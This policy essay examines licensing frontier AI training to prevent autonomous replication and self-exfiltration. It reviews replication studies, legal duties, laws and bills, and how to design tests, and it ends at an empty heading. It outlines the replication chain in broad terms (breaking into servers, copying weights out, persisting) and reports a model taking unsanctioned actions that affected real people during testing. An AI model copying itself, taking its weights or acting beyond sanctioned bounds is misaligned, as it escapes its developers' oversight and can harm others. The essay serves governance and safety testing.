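# License conditions against autonomous replication and self-exfiltration by frontier AI

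## What replication, self-exfiltration and a training license are

A training license is official permission to train an AI model that would be unlawful to train without it. Several proposals would require one for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, which only a few very large companies can afford to build. One reason to require a license is that a model might copy itself to computers its developer does not control. A regulator concerned about this must decide what evidence a company has to provide, before and during training, that its model cannot do so.

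Autonomous replication and self-exfiltration are two different ways a model could get beyond its developer's control. Autonomous replication is when an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. An agent here is a model running inside software (the harness) that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it act over many steps. Self-exfiltration is when a model copies its own weights out of the systems its developer controls. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are effectively a single computer file, and anyone who has that file can run the model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, therefore treats a thief with the weights as being in the same position as the company that trained the model, except that the thief did not pay for the training.

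In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) counted something as a copy only if it ran, did everything the original did (including replicate again), and survived if the original stopped. The last requirement rules out any agent whose model runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet through an API. Such an agent could copy its harness to a hundred machines, but every copy would stop working when the company switched off the server. Pan and colleagues therefore worked mainly with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

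Replication and self-exfiltration can each happen without the other. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had Claude and GPT models break into a server and install a working model from Qwen, an open-weight family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. No Claude or GPT weights left their developers' systems. By the standard of Pan and colleagues, those runs tested the skills needed for self-replication but were not self-replication. Conversely, a model might send its weights to an outside server where nobody ever runs them. Weights can also leave without any act by the model, if an employee or a foreign intelligence service steals them. A license that covered only the model's conduct would not address such theft, and one that covered only theft would miss an agent that spreads using another model's weights.

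### The replication chain

Researchers divide replication into slightly different sets of steps. *RepliBench*, a set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers four: obtaining resources, exfiltrating the weights, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting there. Air and colleagues track eight smaller milestones, from discovering a vulnerable web application to running a copy that answers requests, and then check whether the copy can repeat the process.

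The agent first needs a machine, or the money to rent one. Renting often involves an identity check. The agent could instead break into a machine, which in the experiments of Air and colleagues meant finding a flaw in a web application, extracting a username and password, logging in and gaining administrator rights. Even then, most machines would be useless to the agent, because it needs graphics processors with enough memory to run the model and enough disk space for the weights. The weights of the largest Qwen model in those experiments took up about 119 gigabytes.

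Next the agent needs the weights, and open and closed models differ most at this step. An agent built on an open-weight model can copy the file from the machine it runs on or download it from a public site, as some agents did in those experiments without any suggestion from the researchers. A frontier model behind an API can't access its weights this way. It would have to get into its developer's protected storage and carry the weights out, which is self-exfiltration. Air and colleagues mention that a rogue system might instead train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation) or run its harness on substitute weights.

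Once the weights are on the new machine, the agent installs the software that runs the model, starts it with suitable settings, and starts the harness so that the copy can receive and act on instructions. Pan and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only when both the model and the harness responded.

The copy then has to keep running despite restarts, unpaid bills and scrutiny from the machine's owner. Black and colleagues found that the models they tested were weak at this. Finally, the copy has to repeat the process, or there would be only one stray copy to deal with. In the chained runs of Air and colleagues, each agent passed its original prompt to its copy, which then targeted the next server.

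Replication fails if any step fails, so a regulator can target any of several steps. For the same reason, a failed attempt may show only that the model could not complete one step. A model that cannot pass an identity check can still replicate if a person rents the machine for it, and Black and colleagues name human assistance as one way the remaining gaps could close.

### Capability, propensity and the Beijing red line

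Air and colleagues distinguish capability, whether a system can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries. Testers measure capability by telling an agent to copy itself and seeing how far it gets. For propensity, they give the agent a different task, leave it an opportunity to replicate, and watch whether it tries. Air and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, capability had risen quickly, while uninstructed attempts occurred mostly in scenarios with specific triggers.

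A regulator has reason to care about both capability and propensity. A model that can replicate but has no tendency to do so can still spread if someone instructs it to, and Air and colleagues treat that deliberate use, the AI worm, as a threat in its own right. A model that tries to replicate and fails may have a successor that succeeds. One practical advantage of basing a license condition on capability is that a single success demonstrates it. Propensity can depend on circumstances that no tester thought to set up, and a long run of good behavior is weak evidence of how the model would act in them.

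Replication differs from other dangerous abilities that models may have because it makes the remedy harder. When a model running in one company's data centers misbehaves, the company can switch it off. Once an agent has spread, someone has to find and disable every copy. *Certified Safe* describes the 1937 recall of Elixir Sulfanilamide, an American medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, and they recovered every gallon that remained. They could succeed because the stock only shrank, whereas a replicating agent makes more copies while the recall is under way. In experiments by Air and colleagues, each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes, which they compared with the median of ten days a company takes to detect an intrusion. The comparison overstates the agent's advantage,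 since the target servers had one easy flaw each and no defenses, and reachable machines with the right processors are scarce. It still explains why replication comes up in connection with training and not only with release, since revoking a license has no effect on copies that the license holder cannot reach.

The best-known statement of the concern comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. The second meeting, held in Beijing on March 10 and 11, 2024, produced the statement. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organizers' account, lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories.

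IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. The first, "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", says that no AI model "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model that distilled itself into an equally able successor would also violate it.

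The words "able to" make the Beijing red line a limit on capability. A system that has never tried to copy itself crosses it if it could do so unaided. Because the text requires human assistance as well as approval, even a model that replicates only on command seems to cross it if it can do so without help. On this reading, some systems had crossed the line by March 2025, when Pan and colleagues reported that 11 of the 32 systems they tested had copied themselves unaided. The World Economic Forum (2025) also lists replication among its red lines, but its wording covers conduct, "engaging in unauthorized self-replication", so a model that could replicate without authorization but doesn't would not cross it. License drafters have to choose between these readings, since the Beijing wording would forbid models that the Forum's wording would allow.

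### What a license adds to registration, disclosure and approval before release

The Beijing statement called on governments to enforce its red lines by registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds. It also put the burden on developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines, which registration alone does not do. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, the main tools on offer in the United States. Disclosure obliges a company to reveal information about its systems. Registration puts the company or the model on a list, so that officials know what exists and can respond when something goes wrong. Guha and colleagues liken it to checking a box. Licensing prohibits an activity unless a company persuades officials, who review its case, to let it go ahead. Guha and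 colleagues point out that the names are not always a reliable guide, since pesticide registration in the US involves a detailed review of costs and benefits and works much like a license.

IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* came closer to licensing. It would require frontier developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross the Beijing lines.

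Officials can require a license before a developer releases a model or before it trains one. Many proposals for AI follow the first approach, which is also how medicines are approved for sale. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that a model can be stolen or leaked before its release, so a release license may come too late. Self-exfiltration adds to this risk, because an agent can act while its developer is still testing it. A release license also wouldn't cover a model that a company only uses internally.

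Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats the two gates separately and describes how the earlier one could be introduced gradually. Companies would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear plant operators already write. Eventually they might need approval before starting the run, as is required for certain high-risk biological experiments and rocket launches.

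*Certified Safe* shows what such an application could contain. Companies would apply for training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic calculations that make up training. The company would describe the model and its training data, give a timetable for the computation, and set out its safety measures and the security of its data centers. It would also forecast the model's capabilities at successive checkpoints, which are saved states that testers can examine during training, with a tolerance range around each forecast. If the capabilities at a checkpoint fell outside the range, the company would have to revise its forecasts for the rest of the run. The regulator could pause training if it would probably not have authorized the model described in the revised forecasts.

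The company has reason to forecast accurately, because overestimating a model's ability means paying for unnecessary security and underestimating it risks a pause. Forecasts are especially important for replication because a model could gain the ability halfway through a training run, long after the regulator approved the run.

### Three kinds of condition

A model changes every day it trains, so a license that officials granted once and never reviewed would be of little use. The protection has to come from license conditions, which are requirements the holder must keep meeting or lose the license. Nuclear regulation offers a developed example. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the US rule on what a reactor license must contain, has separate categories for a test to perform, a state to maintain and a limit that triggers an action.

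The tests, called surveillance requirements, are the checks, calibrations and inspections the operator uses to confirm that equipment is in order and the plant is within its limits. The states, called "limiting conditions for operation", are the lowest level of working equipment at which the plant can safely run. If equipment falls below that level, the operator must shut the reactor down or follow a remedy that the license permits until the fault is fixed. Safety limits are bounds on important physical variables. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and find the cause, and may restart only when the Commission authorizes it.

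An operator who follows the permitted remedy can repair an equipment fault and carry on, but after a breach of a safety limit, the regulator decides whether operation can resume. The rule also provides for automatic devices, set to act before the reactor reaches the safety limit. An AI license would need a similar margin, with the stopping point set below the level of ability that the regulator fears. The analogy is weaker on measurement, because instruments measure the pressure in a reactor directly, whereas testers have to infer a model's ability to replicate from how it performs on tasks.

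Five conditions are candidates for a license against replication and self-exfiltration:

- Replication tests are a test to perform: the company has the model attempt the links of the chain, at set points during training, and reports how far it gets.
- A capability threshold is a limit: when a checkpoint reaches a set level of ability, training stops until the regulator allows it to resume.
- Weight security is a state to maintain, in which the developer's defenses are strong enough to stop a specified class of attacker from taking the weights.
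- Monitored test environments are also a state: agents under test run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, while people or software watch what they do and what data leaves.
- Proven ability to shut down combines a state with a test, since the developer must always be able to halt every running instance of the model and must demonstrate it in drills.

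## The legal basis for licensing and the proposals so far

No treaty requires governments to license the training of AI models. More generally, international law requires states to take reasonable measures to stop activities on their territory from seriously harming other states. This duty of due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a government that took proper care does not breach it merely because an accident happened. If the government took no care, it can be in breach even when a private company caused the damage.

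### Pulp mills, hazardous activities and the climate

The leading judgment on what counts as proper care is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river that forms their border. A 1975 treaty requires both countries to prevent pollution of the river. The Court held that this required both adopting "appropriate rules and measures" and exercising "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including control over private operators. It added that, to exercise due diligence, a state planning works that could affect the river must assess their environmental effects beforehand. It also found that general international law now requires such an assessment for any industrial project that may cause significant harm across a border.

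Argentina won only in part. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by failing to cooperate with Argentina and the joint river commission while planning the mills. It also found that Uruguay had not breached any substantive obligation to protect the environment by authorizing the Orion mill, the one that went into operation. A state can therefore violate the procedural part of the duty before any harm occurs, and even if none ever does.

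The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, came closer to describing a license in the articles it adopted in 2001 on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Article 6 requires the state's authorization before anyone begins such an activity, makes a major change to one, or changes a harmless activity into a hazardous one. If the operator breaks the terms, the state must act, and if necessary end the authorization. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, so a state could not dismiss a model's escape just because it is unlikely. The clause on major changes would suit a model that gains new abilities partway through training.

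In July 2025 the International Court of Justice returned to due diligence in an advisory opinion on climate change. It called the standard stringent, given how serious the threat is, and held that a state can be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. It listed granting licenses to explore for fossil fuels among the conduct that could breach the duty. A government may therefore be responsible for issuing a license it should have refused. Advisory opinions do not bind states, although courts and governments give them considerable weight.

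### Does the duty require a license to train AI?

The argument for applying this duty to AI is that an agent that copies itself from server to server can spread across borders, and the state where the developer trains the model is best placed to prevent this. After an escape, the copies may be running in many jurisdictions, and any single government may be able to do little about them. Prevention therefore has to come early, and prior authorization is a recognized way to achieve it. A government's knowledge of the risk also matters, and published research on replication, such as that of Air and colleagues, makes it harder for a government to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

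A government that preferred lighter rules could first argue that the duty does not reach this far. *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion concern the environment. The Commission's articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences", and a model that leaves as data over a network fits those words poorly, even if it later disables physical equipment abroad. The broader principle in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment forbids a state to knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states, but governments disagree about how it applies to computers. The United Kingdom, for example, has said that state practice does not yet establish a specific rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

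The government could also point out that Article 6 is not a treaty obligation. The UN General Assembly has commended the Commission's articles to governments, but states have never turned them into a convention. A court could therefore hold a state to the authorization requirement only if it found that the requirement had become customary law.

Even a government that accepted the duty would have some choice in how to meet it. In *Pulp Mills* the Court noted that general international law does not specify what an environmental assessment must contain, and left the content to each state. By the same reasoning, a government might require developers to register large training runs, assess the risks before they start and admit inspectors, and keep the power to halt a run. It could call those "appropriate rules" as long as it enforced them.

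Whether the measures are appropriate depends partly on their timing, since they must take effect before an escape. A rule that applies only at release would miss an escape during training, so the duty, if it applies, supports binding rules on training itself. It is harder to show that those rules must include a license. Notification combined with a power to halt can be as effective if officials act quickly and have enough staff. If they don't, the training run goes ahead by default, whereas under a license it would wait for approval. A government could cite Article 6 in support of licensing, but the absence of a license requirement would not by itself prove a breach.

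### What existing laws require

Recital 110 of the European Union's AI Act lists models "making copies of themselves" among the possible systemic risks of general-purpose AI. The recitals, which precede the Act's articles, explain the law and guide its interpretation but impose no obligations. The binding articles require providers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against attackers. The Commission can fine a provider or require it to restrict or withdraw a model, but providers do not need the Commission's permission to train or release one.

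California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and must report on each new frontier model when they release it. Catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user, if the consequences would be severe enough. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights and handles the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. SB 53 is therefore unusual in covering both theft and self-exfiltration before release. But each developer sets its own standard, and the state does not have to approve the model. The state can penalize a developer up to $1 million per violation for not publishing or not following its framework.

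New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group that wants mandatory federal standards. ARI found that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

Federal law may weaken or override these state laws. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, would replace much state AI law with federal rules. The legal research group LawAI describes the draft as a compromise in which Representative Lori Trahan, who had strongly supported more oversight, accepted broad preemption of state laws in return for substantial federal policies.

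### Federal control over release

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (the threshold given in Congress Docket's summary of the definitions). Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.

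This gives the government limited control over release. A developer complies by taking part in the tests, and the bill does not require the model to achieve any particular result. "Deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so a company could train a model and use it internally without deploying it. The duty to take part begins before deployment, because the definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. Officials could therefore test a model before release, but the bill gives them no power to stop the training.

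S. 2938 defers the decision on licensing. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which must recommend licensing requirements and analyze what the tests revealed about self-replication and other behaviors. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. As of March 2026, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 showed no progress beyond committee.

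The administration has controlled some model releases without a licensing statute. ARI reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme", and for the companies affected it did work somewhat like a license to release. It had no effect on training, and both developers already had the models when the government stepped in.

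Senate negotiators have since discussed putting a power of this kind into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and had not settled how much power the government would hold. Cruz described the talks in terms of biological and nuclear threats, so it is unclear whether a finding that a model could replicate would be grounds for blocking it.

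### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that comes closest to a training license is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026. It would permanently prohibit systems that surpass human abilities in most domains and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause development of less capable but still advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

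News reports differ on what would follow the pause. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions federal approval only before deployment. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that developers would submit plans to the department before development began. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that a company would need a charter to build advanced AI as well as to sell it, and that the pause would cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations. Wilkins (2026) also reports, in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, that companies would need a permit to work on advanced AI, and that the department could adjust the definition of "advanced" as the technology develops.

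The reports are compatible if the charter gives a company general permission to develop advanced AI and each model then needs separate approval before release. On that reading, the bill controls training through the company's charter, much as a license to operate a laboratory covers many experiments. *Certified Safe* would require an official decision on each training run, which none of the four reports describes. The difference matters for replication because a company might obtain its charter years before it trains a model that can escape.

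The bill's conditions also address replication indirectly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, says the department would monitor models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Its examples of these capabilities are subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorized cyberattacks, and it does not mention copying. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

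The Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The November elections improved its chances somewhat. Wilkins reports that some members of the incoming Democratic majority want to start with a pause on advanced AI, while the position of more moderate Democrats is unknown. If the current Congress does not pass this bill and S. 2938 by January 3, 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

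| Measure | Government permission to train? | Government control over release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Can restrict or withdraw a model; no prior approval | In force |
| California SB 53 | No | No; disclosure only | In force |
| S. 2938 | No | Developer must take part in testing | In committee when last recorded |
| June 2026 restrictions | No | Yes, for particular models | Administration's action, with no licensing statute |
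| Senate draft | None reported | Could block unsafe models | No text published as of mid-September |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, apparently by company charter | Yes | Introduced; lapses in January unless passed |

### Arguments for and against licensing

In 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* made an influential case for government oversight, with licensing as one option. It argued that dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and that models can spread quickly to people who will not use them carefully. Penalties after the event are a weak remedy for such harms.

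Because a model can be stolen before its release, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) considered licenses for three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. For example, Microsoft might need a license for a data center, and OpenAI might need one license to train a model there and another to release it. A single license could instead set conditions for every stage. Smith also wanted regular testing during training and monitoring after release, partly because autonomous replication might appear only once a model was in use.

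Current supporters rely more on the companies' record. ARI claims that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments within the past two years, and that no outside standard prevented this. Casar told reporters that no other industry operates under voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is good evidence for binding rules but weaker evidence for a license in particular, since a law could make the companies' commitments enforceable and still let them decide whether to train a model. A license adds an outside decision before training begins, and the case for that depends mostly on how hard an escape would be to reverse.

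Critics worry that licensing would protect dominant companies. Smith supported licensing but warned that complex or overbroad rules could entrench a handful of powerful firms. A high threshold reduces the problem at first, because only firms that can pay for a very large training run need to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) put the number of frontier labs at roughly five. A new entrant would still have to build a compliance department before earning any revenue from a frontier model, and its established rivals would have helped write the standards. Officials could publish those standards and provide testing facilities to applicants, which would reduce the cost of entry without weakening the requirements.

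Official discretion is a harder problem. *"Safe and Effective"*, an article in The Dossier, an opinion newsletter hostile to AI regulation, argues that once a licensing office exists, politics will determine who gets approved. The article was criticizing a proposal to require approval for every AI product under an undefined standard, which is far broader than a license for a few training runs. The worry also applies to narrow licenses, especially where a department can redefine which models count as advanced. But the June restrictions show that officials can exercise discretion even without a licensing law. A statute could limit officials to published tests, require them to give written reasons and let companies appeal. ARI, which wants the government to be able to stop a deployment, also asks for a clearly defined procedure to limit discretion.

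Licensing would also delay useful models and might keep some from being built. Casar answers that the bill would leave most AI alone, and speaks hopefully of medical breakthroughs. That doesn't fully answer the objection to a license aimed at replication, because many of the skills in the replication chain, such as renting servers, installing software and keeping it running, are ordinary technical work that customers want an agent to do. A regulator that stopped training whenever a model had those skills would stop some of the most useful models. Conditions on security and monitoring cost money but let training continue, so fewer of those benefits are lost.

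An understaffed regulator would add to the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized a proposed federal framework that would require the government to evaluate each model before release but give it no power to block one. Developers could release a model if the evaluators missed their deadline, so the rule would be effective only to the extent that the agency could keep pace. Under a training license, a slow agency would instead leave companies waiting with expensive hardware idle. Smith thought speed might be the most important attribute of any AI regulator, and noted that most of the expertise was in industry and universities.

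Foreign competition is another objection. President Trump has described AI as a race that the United States must win, and Roll Call reports that some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The Sanders and Casar bill would direct the government to seek one. Until an agreement exists, a national license can stop escapes only from that country's laboratories. This still benefits neighboring states, and due diligence requires each state to control only what happens under its own jurisdiction. But it does not answer critics who mainly fear that a less careful country will get ahead.

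### Prior restraint under the First Amendment

In the United States, a licensing law would also have to survive a free-speech challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, government measures that stop speech before it happens. A license requirement restrains an activity in advance, but whether it restrains speech depends on what the government is licensing.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, distinguish a model's weights from the algorithms used to train and run it. They start from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program called Snuffle. Its author, an academic, wanted to publish and teach the program, but export rules required a license. The trial court treated the program as speech. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit separated source code, which people read and discuss, from object code, which instructs a machine. Mark and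 Scher caution that the case is not binding precedent and that the status of software remains unsettled.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, read them and exchange ideas through them. They consider weights closer to object code, since a model may have trillions of them and nobody communicates an idea by discussing them individually. An opponent would reply that a language model exists to produce language, so its function cannot be separated from expression. Mark and Scher accept that people have rights in what they write with a model's help, and that listeners have rights too, but they doubt that courts will treat the model itself as a speaker.

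This analysis is fairly favorable to a training license. Running a computation in a data center and storing the resulting weights is very different from publishing an essay, and it has no audience outside the company yet. The government would have a weaker case if it used the license to stop researchers from publishing a training method. Mark and Scher call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The case for restricting open-weight releases or public access to a model falls in between, because these restrictions affect what people can say and read.

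Mark and Scher expect that courts would allow a licensing scheme as an administrative prior restraint, a permit that officials grant under a set procedure, even if they found that it touched protected speech. The Supreme Court laid down the main safeguards for such permits in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to either allow the film or go to court within a short, fixed period. In court, the censor bore the burden of proof, and the court had to rule promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), on permits for events in parks, the Court did not require the full *Freedman* procedure because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone said. It still required standards clear enough for a court to review. A license that depended on whether a model could copy itself would have a good claim to the more lenient treatment, since the test concerns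 what the model can do and not any message.

The first safeguard Mark and Scher propose is a new law from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance, so an agency that stretched an older statute to license AI training would probably lose in court. They propose that the law state specifically what it covers and define what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins, because a company that already holds a permit has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only applied.

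They take the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one model because it requires a construction permit as well as an operating license. They also expect an AI regime to need accident-prevention features such as air-gapping (keeping a system physically disconnected from outside networks) and protection against exfiltration. They consider agency procedure a larger obstacle to licensing than free speech. Writing a federal rule can take years, and an agency that skips steps risks a lawsuit.

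Constitutional caution and safety also conflict when a law sets a fixed deadline for officials to decide. If they miss it, the law could let the training run proceed, which protects the applicant but rewards a developer whose model is difficult to test. The law could instead keep the run on hold to protect the public, but then an agency could block a company by doing nothing. Congress could reduce the conflict by keeping the run on hold and giving the company quick access to a judge who could order the agency to decide.

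## How mandatory replication tests would work

A company that has to test its model for replication wants a low score, because a model that cannot copy itself gives the regulator no reason to interrupt training. A weak harness, a short time limit or a small number of runs would all help it get one. A license condition therefore has to specify how the company runs the test, as well as require the test itself.

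Published results show how much the testing method matters. By early 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested some of their own models on replication tasks and judged the risk to be minimal. Pan and colleagues, of Fudan University in Shanghai, then followed a similar protocol with open-weight models that ranked well below the companies' models on public leaderboards. Of the 32 systems they tested, 11 copied themselves. The Fudan researchers complained that the companies had published too little about their test harnesses for anyone to reproduce the tests. A regulator with both sets of results could not have told how much of the disagreement came from the models and how much from the testing.

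### What the condition has to fix

The choice of task matters most in designing a test. Testers can require the agent to complete one step of replication or all of them, and they can give it access to the target machine or make it break in. They also have to decide what counts as success. Air and colleagues counted a run as successful once the new copy answered a request, and separately measured whether the copy could take over another server. A license would have to specify which of these results has legal consequences.

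The harness can change a model's result on the same task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), UK AISI, the government institute behind RepliBench, reports that two weeks of improvements to a leading model's harness raised the model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the best harness needed about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) that an unimproved one used. Such efforts to bring out a model's full ability are called elicitation.

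A regulator could require two sets of test runs. In the first, every company would use the regulator's published reference harness, so that results can be compared across companies and years. In the second, each company would use its own best harness, after spending a minimum number of staff-weeks improving it. With the reference harness alone, scores would soon understate what a model can do, because the harness would fall behind the ones the company's engineers use every day.

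The tests also need a minimum number of runs. UK AISI normally repeats each task ten times for each model, and Pan and colleagues did the same. If a model succeeds once in twenty tries on average, ten runs would miss this ability about 60% of the time, which matters most when the result can stop training. The hardware for more runs is affordable. Air and colleagues put the rent of a server that could run their largest Qwen model at $5 to $8 an hour, so a hundred one-hour runs would cost at most $800, plus the cost of running the model under test.

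A company testing its own model has the weights and the best harness, but it also has the most to lose from a high score. Outside testers have less access. UK AISI tests checkpoints through an API, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. It often cannot fine-tune the models (train them further on its own examples) and does not give them as much computing power as it could, so it warns that its scores may be too low. The company could reasonably run the routine tests, with an outside team that has the right to fine-tune repeating a share of them.

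Choosing when to test a model is difficult. A checkpoint from early in training has usually not yet learned to follow instructions or use tools, so the company would have to give a copy some of that later training before the test could measure anything. The first full test should happen, at the latest, before the model gets access to the company's internal systems, where it could do real damage. A better harness can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, so the condition should require a new test when the company adopts one.

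These tests should run on a closed network. UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### RepliBench and the separate skills

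Black and colleagues designed RepliBench by working backward from a successful escape. They adapted fault tree analysis, a method engineers use to find combinations of events that could lead to an accident, and split each of the four domains (resources, weights, computing hardware and persistence) into abilities small enough to test. This gave them 20 task families and 65 individual tasks, although a diagram in the same announcement shows 86.

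In one family of tests, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider and passes simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it has to move a set of weights to a different server past security measures of varying strength. A third family comes close to testing the whole process of autonomous replication. The agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network, and the testers then check whether a copy can do the same. The tests run in a sandbox, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible.

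The best of the seven models tested in early 2025 scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants were used. The score was pass@10, the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This measure is generous because, if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts reaches 50% on pass@10. For a license test, pass@10 is a fair measure of danger if the agent can retry unnoticed, but the success rate for a single attempt is more informative if the first failure would set off an alarm.

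UK AISI later reported results as an average over single attempts. On 11 of the 20 families, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60%. These figures aren't comparable with the pass@10 scores, but they show how quickly the separate skills improved. The models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them.

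Tests of the component tasks are useful mainly for ruling replication out. Black and colleagues argue that a model that cannot do all of the tasks probably cannot replicate, but they do not claim that a model that can do all of them will manage the whole chain. UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* makes the same point about a perfect score. In 2025, a developer could use poor results to argue that its model probably could not replicate, but this argument applies to fewer models as scores rise.

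None of the seven models could pass the simulated identity check, which required a photograph and a matching identity card, but a human helper could do that step for them. A license test should therefore start the agent at each stage with the earlier stages already complete, so that failure at one stage does not hide what the model could do at later ones.

### The Fudan studies and the objection that they set a low bar

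Researchers at Fudan University tested the whole copying process as a single task. Their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), used two open-weight models. A system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 copied itself in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Qwen2.5 did so in 9 of 10.

For the larger study of 32 systems, Pan and colleagues told each agent to replicate itself but did not explain how. They gave it ten trials, with a two-hour limit for the largest models. At every step, the harness prompted the model to describe its situation, identify what was missing, note what it had learned and plan three steps ahead. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. Only models that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, ever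 succeeded.

Critics objected that this was a low bar because the agent already had access to the target machine. The remaining work was mostly routine command-line tasks, such as copying files, starting programs and checking that they responded. The agent did not have to break in, earn money, pass an identity check or avoid detection. This is a good objection to the first study's title if readers take it to mean that these systems could have spread across the internet, but it is a weaker objection to the test itself. A model that cannot copy itself to a machine it already has access to is unlikely to manage it on a machine it must first break into, so a regulator could use the Fudan task as an inexpensive screen for early checkpoints and save the harder tests for models that pass.

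### Palisade's test of the whole chain

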